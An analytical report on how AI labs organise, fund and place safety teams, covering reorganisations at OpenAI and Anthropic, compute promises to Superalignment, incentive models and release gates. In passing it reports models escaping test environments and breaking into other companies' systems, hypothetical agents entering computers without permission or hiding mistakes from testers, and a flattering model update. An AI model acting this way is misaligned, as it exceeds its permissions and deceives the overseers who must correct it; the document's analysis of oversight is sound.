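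The argument for early involvement is good. Red teamers interviewed in China also complained that developers brought them in after building the software. But Chen treats the faster schedule as something to adapt to, although OpenAI sets it. Slowing the releases would also have eased the coordination problem.

A critical commentary, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, argues that the reporting line matters more than how many safety leaders have left. Safety teams now report to Glaese, and she reports to Chen, who is responsible for producing new models. Glaese can therefore settle disagreements between her safety staff and her researchers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, runs the product organisation, so a dispute with a product team still has to be settled across two parts of the company. The merger brought safety closer to research much more than it brought safety closer to sales.

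Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, writes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Either the first merger didn't last or it left the coordination problem unsolved. Gizmodo reads the move generously, suggesting that the industry is young and the points where a model needs checking keep changing, so the teams have to be reorganised. It adds that there is no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products faster. That is fair, although such evidence would mostly be in internal messages.

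Reorganisations can also disrupt work, whatever their motives. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), relaying Wired, describes a messy reorganisation of the alignment teams just as it emerged that OpenAI's models had escaped their test environments and broken into other companies' systems. People who have just changed managers may not know whom to call about such an incident. The attack on Hugging Face came to light only after Chen's memo, so it can't have been the reason for the merger, and no public evidence shows that the merger contributed to the attack.

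### What happened to Preparedness

OpenAI created its Preparedness team in 2023 to assess catastrophic risks from its most advanced models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led it until July 2024. According to Reuters' *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp*, Sam Altman then moved him to a research project that Altman called very important, and two other executives took over the team. One of them, Lilian Weng, left the company later that year, and the other, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, was working on healthcare by spring 2025.

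In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness at about $550,000 a year. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), Altman wrote that models were improving quickly and starting to present "some real challenges". SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the new head would sit within Safety Systems, test models for dangerous capabilities and work across research, policy and product teams. On paper, preparedness was a central team inside a larger safety organisation, with one person responsible for considering all the risks together.

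The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. The company called this "streamlining" (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed the report and objected that no single team now had a complete view of the risks.

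"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said, adding that research leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, "our head of safety". ETV Bharat changed the headline of *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) after receiving the same statement. Constantin's article gained a note admitting that its publisher should have asked for comment first. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at that point.

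Both sides agree that OpenAI divided the work by subject among senior people, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. This matters most for risks that cross subjects. A model might have a little too much knowledge of biology and also be able to break into the computers of a company that sells DNA, and each lead could reasonably judge their own part acceptable. If the leads meet regularly and someone writes one assessment of the whole model, they still work as a team. If only Jain puts the parts together, the arrangement depends on how much time she has. It is unclear from the newspaper's report and OpenAI's statement which of these is happening.

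There is some evidence that OpenAI kept assessing models under the framework and acted on the results. In September it rated its model Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the first model to receive that rating, and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and launch while it strengthened the safeguards.

Jain appears to be running safety at OpenAI at the end of 2026. In July she became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese, while OpenAI looked for a permanent successor to Heidecke. The August statement dropped the word "interim", and news coverage since then doesn't seem to name anyone else. OpenAI did not name a separate head of Preparedness in its reply to the Financial Times.

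Madry also returned to OpenAI in October 2026, after leaving in May, to work on safety with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). Pachocki said he had asked Madry to help with questions about the pace of progress and what it should mean for the company's strategy. OpenAI now seems to have one group within research that tests models and a senior adviser who works with the chief scientist on larger questions, some of which Brundage's team used to ask. Working directly with Pachocki may give Madry more influence than that team had, but the arrangement depends on one person and could end if he were reassigned.

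### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic chose a different arrangement in March 2026, when it brought three existing research teams into an Anthropic Institute led by co-founder Jack Clark, who also became Head of Public Benefit. The teams are the Frontier Red Team; Societal Impacts, which studies how people use models; and Economic Research, which tracks the models' effects on jobs and the economy. Anthropic describes the staff as machine-learning engineers, economists and social scientists, and says the Institute will report candidly, using information that only the builders of frontier models have.

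Anthropic also used the Institute to recruit. Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, joined to study how AI could change economic activity, and Matt Botvinick, a former research director at Google DeepMind, joined to lead work on the rule of law. A professor may find it easier to join an organisation that resembles a research centre than a department of a software company. Zoë Hitzig previously studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, and her job is to connect the economics work to the training of models. Her post is a sensible response to the usual weakness of institutes, where an economist could otherwise study how chatbots affect wages for years without meeting the people who decide how the chatbots behave.

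The Institute is at most semi-independent. Clark helped found Anthropic, which pays the staff and controls the data. The company announced no separate board or budget for the Institute, no guaranteed right to publish and no power to hold back a model. It did say that what the Institute learns will inform how the whole company acts, but outsiders cannot enforce that intention. Anthropic put its policy staff, who argue for the company's positions on matters such as export controls, in a separate organisation under Sarah Heck. This gives the Institute's researchers some protection from pressure to supply convenient findings.

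Having a co-founder in charge is an advantage for as long as he stays interested. Clark can take an unwelcome result straight to colleagues he started the company with, which an ordinary research manager can't do. But Superalignment was also led by a co-founder, and it did not survive his departure. Another difficulty is that Anthropic's listing in November gives lawyers a legitimate reason to read a candid report before anyone else does, because a public company has to be careful about when and how it releases information that could move its share price.

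The red team needs early access to unreleased models and a say in what happens to them, while the economists mostly need data and time. Putting them together helps if the economists can study whose jobs are affected when the red team finds a new capability. It would do harm if the red team began to focus on public reports and worked less with the people preparing the next release. One sign of this would be that the red team hears about launch dates only when they are announced.

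### What distance gains and loses

A team far from the product can study questions that no product manager would fund, and can compare several products and say that none of them is good enough. But it misses what people learn casually by working together, such as which test an engineer privately distrusts.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would host embedded evaluators, whom it calls assessors, from four safety and research organisations. Their position shows how much information evaluators can miss when they are kept at a distance from the company. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that assessors from only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom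 OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

An employee in a central team can read internal messages and talk informally with anyone in the company. But she also holds shares, needs a promotion and wants her colleagues to like her, so she has more to fear from criticising the company than an outside assessor does. The assessor, however, may not know what to ask. Because each can find things the other would miss, a lab gains more from having both than from trying to decide how independent a single team should be.

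Distance also affects which problems a team chooses. A psychologist embedded in the voice-assistant team will probably study bedtime reminders, because she could have an answer before the launch. In an institute, she might study whether teenagers who grow up with such assistants find it harder to make friends. Both are reasonable projects for a psychologist, but a product manager would see the friendship study as a failure after six months, and researchers at an institute might find the reminder study trivial.

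Some critics think the organisation chart matters less than the habits of the people on it. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left in October 2026 and blamed the company's culture rather than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He wanted labs to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection against human error. His proposal is partly about structure, because a second layer helps only if the people in it can disagree with the people in the first.

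### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Google has mostly moved its specialists closer to model development. It merged its Google Brain research group with DeepMind in April 2023. In early 2024 Google DeepMind formed an AI Safety and Alignment organisation, and that April Google moved its responsible AI teams from the general research division into Google DeepMind so that they would be nearer to the people building the models. DeepMind said in April 2025 that two internal councils work alongside these teams. One, led by the co-founder Shane Legg, makes recommendations on the risks of very capable AI. The other, co-chaired by the chief operating officer, reviews projects against Google's AI principles. This arrangement is close to the merged placement, with committees added so that some disputes reach people outside the project. The councils still consist of the lab's own senior staff, who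 share its interest in keeping up with rivals.

Microsoft has divided the work between a central office that writes rules and specialists in the product divisions who apply them. It set up the central office, the Office of Responsible AI, in 2019. A separate Ethics and Society team, which helped designers and engineers apply the company's principles in products, had about 30 people at its largest in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven, and Microsoft laid off the rest in March 2023. At a meeting about the reorganisation, according to a recording later obtained by journalists, an executive told the team that the company's leaders were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft said it had increased the number of people doing such work in its product teams and the central office over the previous six years.

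Setting rules is a different job from helping people apply them. Microsoft's central office could still tell designers that a product must treat users fairly, but the people who used to help them work out what that meant had gone. Microsoft's responsible AI reports from 2024 and 2025 still describe both the central office and the specialists in its divisions.

Meta dissolved a Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people in September 2022 and then its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most of the second team moved to the group building generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said this would bring them closer to core product development, and OpenAI made a similar argument three years later. In 2025 Meta reorganised its AI work again, under the name Meta Superintelligence Labs, and cut about 600 jobs from it that October. After these changes, an outsider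 can't easily tell how many of the original specialists still do responsible AI work or who manages them.

These accounts of the three companies end in 2025, and any of the companies may have moved its teams since. The accounts also come largely from press coverage of closures. Journalists rarely report that a company kept its safety team where it was, so the public record probably makes such teams look less stable than they are.

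Chinese companies publish even less about where such staff fit in the organisation. Since December 2023, national rules have required organisations doing ethically sensitive AI research to set up an ethics review committee, so many labs should have one. SenseTime, a listed AI company, has described its committee, which includes outside experts, in its public reports. But reviewing projects is different from testing models, and it is hard to find comparable accounts of who does the testing at DeepSeek or Moonshot AI and whom they report to.

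### The robotics team

Labs absorb other specialist teams too. In November 2026 OpenAI broke up its robotics team, moving the research to Chen and the applied work and hardware to Brockman. The company said robotics remained part of its long-term strategy and that the change would speed it up. Ryan reports that OpenAI had concluded its general models could handle robotics tasks without a separate organisation. OpenAI had closed an earlier robotics effort in 2020 and started again in 2024.

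The company had some evidence for its view. In a simulation study by Nvidia, an agent based on GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 74.8% of robotics tasks, compared with 51% for the leading specialised models. Success in simulation may not carry over to real robots, so the result doesn't prove that the specialists are unnecessary, but it is relevant because it compares them directly with an alternative. A lab that dissolves a safety team usually has no such comparison to support its decision.

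According to Dataconomy, the teams behind OpenAI's video generator, Sora, and its image generator, DALL-E, were also short of resources. OpenAI had wound down several other projects outside language models. Chen replied that the company remained committed to long-term research and that putting research into use improved the science by speeding up feedback. His case for moving safety closer to model development is similar. He appears to have a general view of how research should work at OpenAI, which he applies to both roboticists and safety researchers.

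Learning from deployment suits roboticists better than safety researchers. Customers quickly complain about a robot that drops things, but if nobody has yet misused a model's dangerous ability, deployment may give no feedback about it until it is too late. A lab that believes in learning from deployment therefore has a reason to keep some safety researchers out of deployment work.

### Choosing a placement

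A central team makes sense when several products share a hazard and the lab is willing to make the team's approval compulsory. It needs enough staff to respond quickly, or product managers will have a good reason to bypass it. Embedding specialists in product teams works better for faults that are specific to one product, change every week and are easy to reverse. An embedded specialist should have a second manager from her own field and a way to share findings with her counterparts in other teams.

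Merging the safety and research teams suits problems that engineers have to fix in training, such as a model learning to deceive its testers, because a safety researcher in another department can do little about them. The danger is that the head of the merged team settles every dispute in private, so someone outside the team should see the test results and any objections before the head summarises them.

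An institute suits long-term research whose results matter to people outside the company. Its researchers need written rights to access data and publish their findings, preferably agreed before they find anything that could embarrass the company. Reporting to the board works best when limited to a few large decisions in which the chief executive has a strong personal or financial interest. The board committee that receives the reports needs staff who can examine the evidence themselves.

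The lab with the voice assistant could use several of these arrangements at once. The psychologist in the product team would get the bedtime reminder built, a central team would set a rule for every product that teenagers use, and an institute could study their sleep for a year. A small lab with one psychologist has to choose, and should probably embed her in the product team while the design is still changing and give her direct access to someone senior outside that team.

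### When a lab dissolves a team

Dissolving a team doesn't by itself show that a lab has stopped caring about the work, partly because some labs dissolve teams all the time. Suppose a lab that neglects safety has an 80% chance of breaking up a given safety team within two years, and a careful lab that constantly reorganises has a 60% chance. An observer who started at even odds should then be about 57% confident after a breakup that the lab is neglectful (0.8/(0.8 + 0.6)). If careful labs rarely reorganised and their chance was 10%, the breakup should raise that confidence to about 89%. These percentages are invented, but OpenAI's treatment of its robotics and image teams suggests that the company is closer to the first case.

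Members of a disbanded team may also continue their work under another name. The AGI Readiness team's economists kept working as economists, and OpenAI rated Astra's cyber capability after reportedly disbanding the team responsible for such ratings. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a community safety report with new protections for teenagers in October 2026 and a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads in November.

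These are signs of activity, but they are poor evidence that the same work continued. Protecting teenagers is worthwhile, but it wasn't Superalignment's goal. When a lab moves specialists into teams with deadlines, it will probably keep the tasks that a release requires and let the others lapse without anyone deciding to end them. An outsider would learn more by picking one of the old team's tasks, such as a yearly study of how well people could control a much more capable model, and asking who does it now and when they last completed it.

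## Dividing staff, time and computing power between safety and product

A safety team can report to the right person and still achieve little if it lacks staff, time and computing power. The person who divides these between safety work and products usually wants both to go well. An economic model from 1991 helps to explain why they may still give safety too little.

### Why well-meaning managers neglect what they can't measure

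A manager with ten engineers could have them build a shopping feature or investigate whether the lab's agent hides its mistakes. Her director would see the feature's revenue every week, but nobody could tell him how much trouble the investigation had prevented, because that trouble would never have occurred.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, examined what happens when one person has several tasks and the employer can measure some of them better than others. In a simple version of their model, a worker spends p units of effort on product work and s units on safety work. Her expected pay is

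pay = w + a·p + b·s,

where w is a fixed salary, and a and b are the rewards for each unit of effort on the two tasks. The efforts are interchangeable, meaning that an hour of one tires her as much as an hour of the other, so only the total matters to her. If she moves one unit from safety to product, she works just as hard as before and her pay changes by a − b. When a is larger than b, every such move pays, and she continues until s is zero. She will work on both only if a equals b. If nobody can measure safety work, b is zero, and even a small bonus for product work attracts all her effort.

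Rewards can include promotion, praise and next year's hiring budget as well as money. The satisfaction of having done the right thing also counts and adds to b, so a manager who cares about safety is harder to draw away from it. But in this version of the model, she still gives it nothing if the other rewards outweigh her concern. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2016), which awarded Holmström a share of that year's economics prize, applied the idea to whole companies, arguing that a manager whose performance pay emphasises short-term cash flow may neglect the company's long-term health.

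This neglect loses the lab a lot of value when each task has diminishing returns. Suppose a task given e units of effort yields 10√e units of value to the lab, and the manager has ten units of effort to divide between two tasks. An even split yields 10√5 + 10√5 ≈ 44.7. Putting everything into one task yields 10√10 ≈ 31.6, or 29% less. The even split is best because an extra unit of effort adds roughly 5/√e, so it adds more to the task that has had less.

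The all-or-nothing split depends on a reward that rises by the same amount with every unit of effort. If the director instead rewards results, which grow more slowly as effort increases, the manager shifts only part of the effort. When the director values product results k times as much as safety results, the manager's best split is k² units of product work for every unit of safety work.

| How the director rewards results | Product effort | Safety effort | Value to the lab |
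|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both equally | 5 | 5 | 44.7 |
| Product counts twice as much | 8 | 2 | 42.4 |
| Product counts three times as much | 9 | 1 | 40.0 |
| Safety counts for nothing | 10 | 0 | 31.6 |

Most of the loss comes in the last row. A single unit of safety work recovers almost two-thirds of what the lab loses by doing none, so a small guaranteed share could do a lot of good. But some safety work is useless below a certain size. If an experiment on a frontier model needs three units and the manager gives it one, the lab gets 30 from the product and nothing from the experiment, which is a worse result than if it had skipped the experiment.

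### Weaker bonuses, separate jobs and better measures

The equation suggests a few remedies. The lab can reduce *a* by weakening the bonus for product work. Holmstrom and Milgrom say their model can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well. A person on a fixed salary has no financial reason to prefer either task, and most people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

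Some staff will work less hard without the bonus, though. In the example, a team that splits its effort evenly could cut its total effort from ten units to five and still produce as much as the team with the bonus (2 × 10√2.5 ≈ 31.6). Effort probably wouldn't fall that far, but the lab might lose its keenest product managers to a rival that pays bonuses for launches. Employees' shares also reward commercial success, and changing the salary scheme doesn't remove that incentive.

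Another remedy is to give the tasks to different people. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* gives the example of a school, which can pay one teacher a bonus for mathematics scores and another only a salary. A lab could likewise pay bonuses to product engineers and only a salary to safety researchers. But the researchers would still need the engineers' help, and an engineer who spends an afternoon explaining the code to them loses time that counts towards his bonus. A manager whose own bonus depends on revenue would also still have a reason to favour product over safety when deciding how many people to hire for each.

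Some companies combine the tasks instead. Ren and colleagues found that red teamers, who attack a model to find its faults, often had to work on the defences as well, partly because resources were short. Testers in this position have some reason not to look too hard, since every fault they find adds to their work. More than half of the people interviewed had been red teaming for less than a year, so many were doing both jobs with little experience of either.

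The lab can also raise b by measuring safety work better. For example, it could secretly plant 20 faults in a test version of a model and count how many the team finds. Someone has to spend time designing realistic faults, and testers may become good at finding only planted ones. A poor measure can do more harm than none. If the lab pays for each fault reported, it will receive many reports of trivial faults.

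### What 161 studies found

The August 2026 review by Deng and colleagues provides the broadest evidence on whether companies give responsible AI work too few resources. It covers peer-reviewed studies of people doing this work in industry, published between 2018 and August 2025. The reviewers began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They read all 161 resulting papers without using generative AI. Of these, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some using more than one method.

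More than 120 of the papers mentioned that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Many studies described teams as severely short of people, especially designers, policy specialists and staff who deal with users. Companies that had engineers and data scientists tended to put them on the main model first. Even middle and senior managers who worked on responsible AI often used their hiring budgets for product and model development, much as one would expect from the 1991 model.

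Staff were also short of time. They often had to fit their tests into product teams' schedules, which left room only for superficial bias checks. Leaders tended to resist responsible AI work when it would cost money or delay a launch. People took on tasks outside their own jobs to keep the work going, which many studies identified as a major cause of burnout. Some of their colleagues avoided the work and chose projects with better resources. Good engineers notice which teams can't get anything done, so a shortage of staff can make itself worse. Start-ups had more trouble than large companies.

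The review also found improvement. In the earlier studies, people often tested for unfairness only after a public scandal, or discovered it by accident. Many of those interviewed since 2023 had regular procedures, and some developers tested out of habit where their employers supported them in learning the tools. More teams now look for bias in the data while they are still defining the problem. Even with more dedicated jobs, staff report that they are far outnumbered by the teams building the models.

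The figure of 120 measures how often researchers heard the complaint, not how large the shortage was. It is also a rough count, since Deng and colleagues give the same "more than 120" for papers that found a lack of training. Most of the people interviewed did responsible AI work themselves, and staff in almost any department will say they need more colleagues. Stronger evidence would come from asking product engineers the same questions, or from following a company before and after it doubled a team. Only two of the 161 papers reported controlled experiments.

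Few of the studies looked at companies like OpenAI or Anthropic. Most concerned older kinds of AI, such as systems that predict whether a borrower will repay, and only nine included anyone from Asia. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear how far the findings apply to large generative models and call for research inside the frontier labs. The shortages they describe are common enough that a frontier lab should expect them, but a lab with billions in revenue might have plenty of staff and still lack chips.

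### OpenAI's promise of 20%

When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, it publicly committed a fifth of "the compute we've secured to date" to the team's work over four years, but the team lasted ten months.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people who knew the team's work, all of whom said that the team never received anything close to the promised amount. The team's chips came from the ordinary research budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between reviews, but leaders routinely turned the team down. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said that the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

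The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Some of the sources feared for their jobs or for shares they might lose by criticising the company. That is a good reason for anonymity, but anonymity makes their accounts harder to check. Leike, the team's co-leader, wrote openly after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and then reinstated him. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work. He had been the only member with enough influence to win it chips. But one source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. On either account, the team relied on persuading senior colleagues every few months, although the public promise seemed to make this unnecessary.

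According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it in the fourth. To see how much this matters, suppose OpenAI had 10,000 chips in July 2023 (an invented number):

| Reading of the promise | Chip-years over four years | Chip-years in the first ten months |
|---|---:|---:|
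| 20% of the chips, every year | 8,000 | 1,667 |
| 5% of the chips, every year | 2,000 | 417 |
| 1% a year for three years, then 17% | 2,000 | 83 |

On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team a twentieth of what it would get on the first reading and still been on schedule when the team closed. Anyone who overlooked the words "to date" would have expected far more, because if the company doubled its chips every year, 20% of all of them would come to 30,000 chip-years (a chip-year is one chip running for a year).

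A later article, daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, summarises a New Yorker investigation and reports that the team received 1–2% of OpenAI's compute. This figure is second-hand, and it is a share of everything OpenAI had at the time, so it is not directly comparable with a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It is consistent with what Kahn's sources said.

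OpenAI could have made a promise that outsiders could check. With the invented 10,000 chips, it might have said:

Until July 2027, OpenAI will keep 2,000 chips, or newer chips of equal power, available for research on controlling superhuman AI. An outside auditor will report each quarter how many chip-hours researchers requested, received and used. If OpenAI closes the team doing this research, the chips will go to whoever takes over the work.

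This version sets the amount for each year and specifies what happens after a reorganisation. The auditor's report would also show whether a team couldn't get chips or didn't need them. Superalignment had only about 25 people, who might have struggled to use a fifth of the company's computing power well. But leaders kept refusing the team's requests, so it evidently wanted more than it had.

A lab would have reasons to avoid such wording. Competitors could learn something about how many chips the lab owns, although the auditor could publish percentages instead. Keeping the promise would also leave expensive chips idle between experiments, although the lab could lend them to other teams if safety researchers could get them back within a day. The main difficulty is probably that the lab can't know in 2023 what it will want its chips for in 2027, but that uncertainty is also why a promise would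 be worth having.

When Leike left, Altman and Greg Brockman replied that OpenAI needed rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn describes this as a shift towards testing models in development and away from theoretical work on future ones. Testing current models is useful safety work, but OpenAI also needs it to sell them, so among kinds of safety work it was already the least likely to run short of chips.

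### How much labs give to safety now

Labs don't usually publish how many people work on safety or how much computing power they use. Even the breakdown that analysts have reported from Anthropic's share filing leaves this unclear. Safety research would be part of the $6.5 billion spent on compute that didn't go to serving customers, along with the training of new models.

Older numbers are incomplete. Superalignment, with 25 people, was only one of OpenAI's safety teams. By August 2024 Fortune had named eight more researchers who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman, but a list of departures doesn't show how many people stayed or whom the company hired.

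A lab that published a figure for its safety work would have to say what it had counted. For example, a lab with 5,000 employees might have 60 who do long-term safety research, 190 who test new models, 250 who protect the company's computers and 500 who deal with customers who break the rules. It could truthfully say that 1.2%, 5%, 10% or 20% of its staff work on safety, depending on how many of these groups it included. Computing power is equally hard to classify, because one training run may teach a model both to write better code and to refuse to write viruses. An outsider would learn more from several years of figures based on the same narrow definition than from a single broad total.

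### When safety helps to sell the product

Sometimes a lab doesn't have to choose between safety and product. The best historical example is training with human feedback, in which researchers adjust a model using people's comparisons of its answers. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Leike and Paul Christiano, showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was closer to what they wanted. After about 900 comparisons, the robot learned to do a backflip. The researchers did this work for safety reasons, because it's hard to write down exactly what a machine should do and dangerous to get it slightly wrong.

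OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, which was trained with a similar method, came out that November. Safety researchers had developed the method to make AI follow people's wishes, but it also made AI much easier to sell.

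However, it took more than five years, and nobody in 2017 could have promised a product manager that it would work. A rule that most projects should show results within six months might have ended the project. Discounting alone needn't have, because at the illustrative 20% rate used earlier, $100 million arriving after five years still counts as $40 million.

The method also has the weakness that the 1991 model describes. An answer's honesty is much harder to measure than a user's approval, so training can favour answers that please people over true ones. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

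Customers now want agents that can finish long tasks without supervision, which gives labs a commercial reason to make agents reliable. If a task takes 50 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole task correctly only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 99.9% a step, it succeeds about 95% of the time. Customers will quickly notice that difference and pay for it. Much of the work that improves reliability, such as getting the agent to stay within its permissions and report when it is stuck, also makes the agent safer.

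Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against rare faults. Suppose an agent sends a company's passwords to a stranger once in every 100,000 tasks. A customer who gives it 1,000 tasks a year has about a 1% chance of encountering the fault that year. If all the lab's customers together give it ten million tasks a week, the fault will occur about 100 times a week. Only the lab can see the whole problem, so it can't wait for customers to ask for protection.

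Research in ordinary technology companies supports the idea that work gets more resources when there is demand for it. In two of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, work on explaining AI decisions gained support after customers asked for it. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Several of the product managers among them thought companies couldn't use new models at all without this work, because businesses don't want a chatbot that invents facts or insults people.

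The interests of safety and product teams diverge when a safeguard removes something customers like. One scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues that their team had wanted to block certain sensitive requests to a generative AI product because people might misuse it. The product team saw answering those requests as an exciting selling point. Both teams wanted a good product, but the product team owned it and, after some argument, kept the feature while accepting more cautious advice about other parts of the system.

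### Safety work with no buyer

No customer is paying for research on controlling models more capable than any now on sale. Nobody can buy such a model yet, and if one escaped control, most of those harmed would probably never have bought anything from the lab. This research also needs the same chips and engineers as the next product. The lab may benefit from it one day, as it did from research on training models with human feedback, but a manager can't include that in a quarterly plan without knowing when it will happen.

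Ahlawat and colleagues found a similar gap on a smaller scale. Ethics staff got results when they could present a problem as a matter of law, product quality or public embarrassment. A product manager who worked on fairness said that when fairness seriously hurt the product and there was no legal risk, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today." An engineer who wanted to promote better local news and civic content met resistance because too few people saw it to affect the product team's main targets. Another interviewee compared the usual arguments for ethics work with being able to say that "this can contribute 20% to our main goal metric". The paper's title, *Minimum Viable Ethics*, refers to this narrow range of possible work.

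Regulators, like buyers, can push companies to fund safety work. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement." Deng and colleagues also found that the prospect of a law could persuade companies to fund responsible AI before the law took effect. But legal duties also compete with other safety work. One person said their team used to work on explaining AI decisions to users but had moved to meeting compliance requirements, and felt that it now worked more for the company than for its users.

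A public crisis can also free up resources. Ethics teams told Ahlawat and colleagues that they had more freedom to change products during elections or after bad publicity, and one engineer turned an emergency fix into a longer project. Relying on crises is a poor way to fund research on dangers that have not yet caused one, and teams that spend their time on emergencies have little left for prevention.

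### Ring-fenced budgets, shared goals and assigned engineers

A ring-fenced budget sets aside money, people or chips that a manager can't use for anything else. It suits work without a buyer, because a manager would otherwise always choose a product over it. In the example with ten units of effort, reserving one for safety would raise the total value from 31.6 to 40, if one unit is enough to do something useful. The reserve has to last longer than the product team's planning cycle. Superalignment was promised a ring-fenced share of chips, but that share was effectively up for negotiation every quarter and so wasn't protected.

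Ring-fencing wastes resources if the safety team can't use them, and it encourages managers to relabel product work as safety work. A product team may request money from the safety budget for a filter that its customers had demanded anyway. The reserved amount also tends to become a maximum, since a director can refuse any further request by pointing out that safety already has its share. There is little evidence on how ring-fenced budgets work in practice, and the interviews in *Minimum Viable Ethics* deal mostly with the other two arrangements.

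Shared goals require the product team to meet a safety target as well as its own. Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees had tried joint performance targets and written working agreements with product teams. These helped them get regular cooperation from teams that had previously ignored them. Ahlawat and colleagues recommend putting such targets in the same system as the product team's other goals, so that helping the ethics team no longer depends on goodwill. In the 1991 model, this raises b.

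Shared goals suit measurable problems that the product team can fix, such as an agent deleting files it should have left alone. They work badly when the measure is weak, because the product team will meet the target in the easiest way. A safety goal that counts for 5% of a manager's review is also easy to sacrifice for a launch that counts for 50%. A lab can find out whether the goal matters by checking what happened to the last manager who missed it. If she was still promoted on time, other managers will have concluded that they can miss it too.

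Assigning engineers to the safety team lets it build things without asking other teams for favours. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, partly because a fix takes engineering time and may change the product. At one company, the product team hadn't given ethics staff access to the version of the system that customers used, so they had to write their own programs to collect its answers. A team with its own engineers can do this sort of work quickly. It can also offer to build a fix as well as demand one, and product managers find such offers easier to accept.

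These engineers may worry that leaving a successful product will slow their careers. They also need to stay on the safety team long enough to be useful. If the product team borrows them back whenever a launch is late, the safety team loses them just when it has the most to test.

In 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers, nearly 3% of its roughly 5,300 staff, to security, reliability and privacy work. The transfer is a more convincing commitment than a statement about priorities because Anthropic gave up whatever those engineers would otherwise have built. But banks and hospitals also ask about security, reliability and privacy before they buy, so the move is better evidence that Anthropic will put staff on safety work its customers want than on safety work nobody has asked for.

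Neither the interviews nor the transfer can show which arrangement prevents the most harm. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed people at business software and social media companies in 2023 and based their recommendations on what those people said had helped. They did not compare companies with and without assigned engineers. A manager therefore has to choose between the arrangements largely by the kind of work involved.

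A shared goal is probably enough for the agent that deletes files, because customers will complain if the product team doesn't meet it. Testing whether the agent hides its mistakes requires engineers who can build the test and will still be there when the next model arrives. Research on controlling future models needs chips and staff reserved for several years. The research manager should record every request the lab refuses, because otherwise nobody may notice that the reserve is gone until the researchers leave.

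## Deciding releases when safety findings and product dates conflict

Suppose a lab has told customers its new office agent will go on sale on 1 March. In mid-February a security specialist finds that the agent sometimes breaks into computers it has no permission to use, and she asks for two more weeks of tests. The product manager has already paid for the advertising. If the lab has no rule for settling such disputes, the decision may depend on who speaks to the chief executive last.

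Labs write safety frameworks partly to decide in advance what happens when safety findings conflict with product dates. The release gates in these frameworks have similar steps, though each lab names them differently.

### The steps of a release gate

The lab should set the threshold for its release gate before it has a model to sell. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches the Critical level if, for example, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development too. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also tie safeguards to dangerous abilities, and Google DeepMind adds lower alert thresholds to give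 its staff warning.

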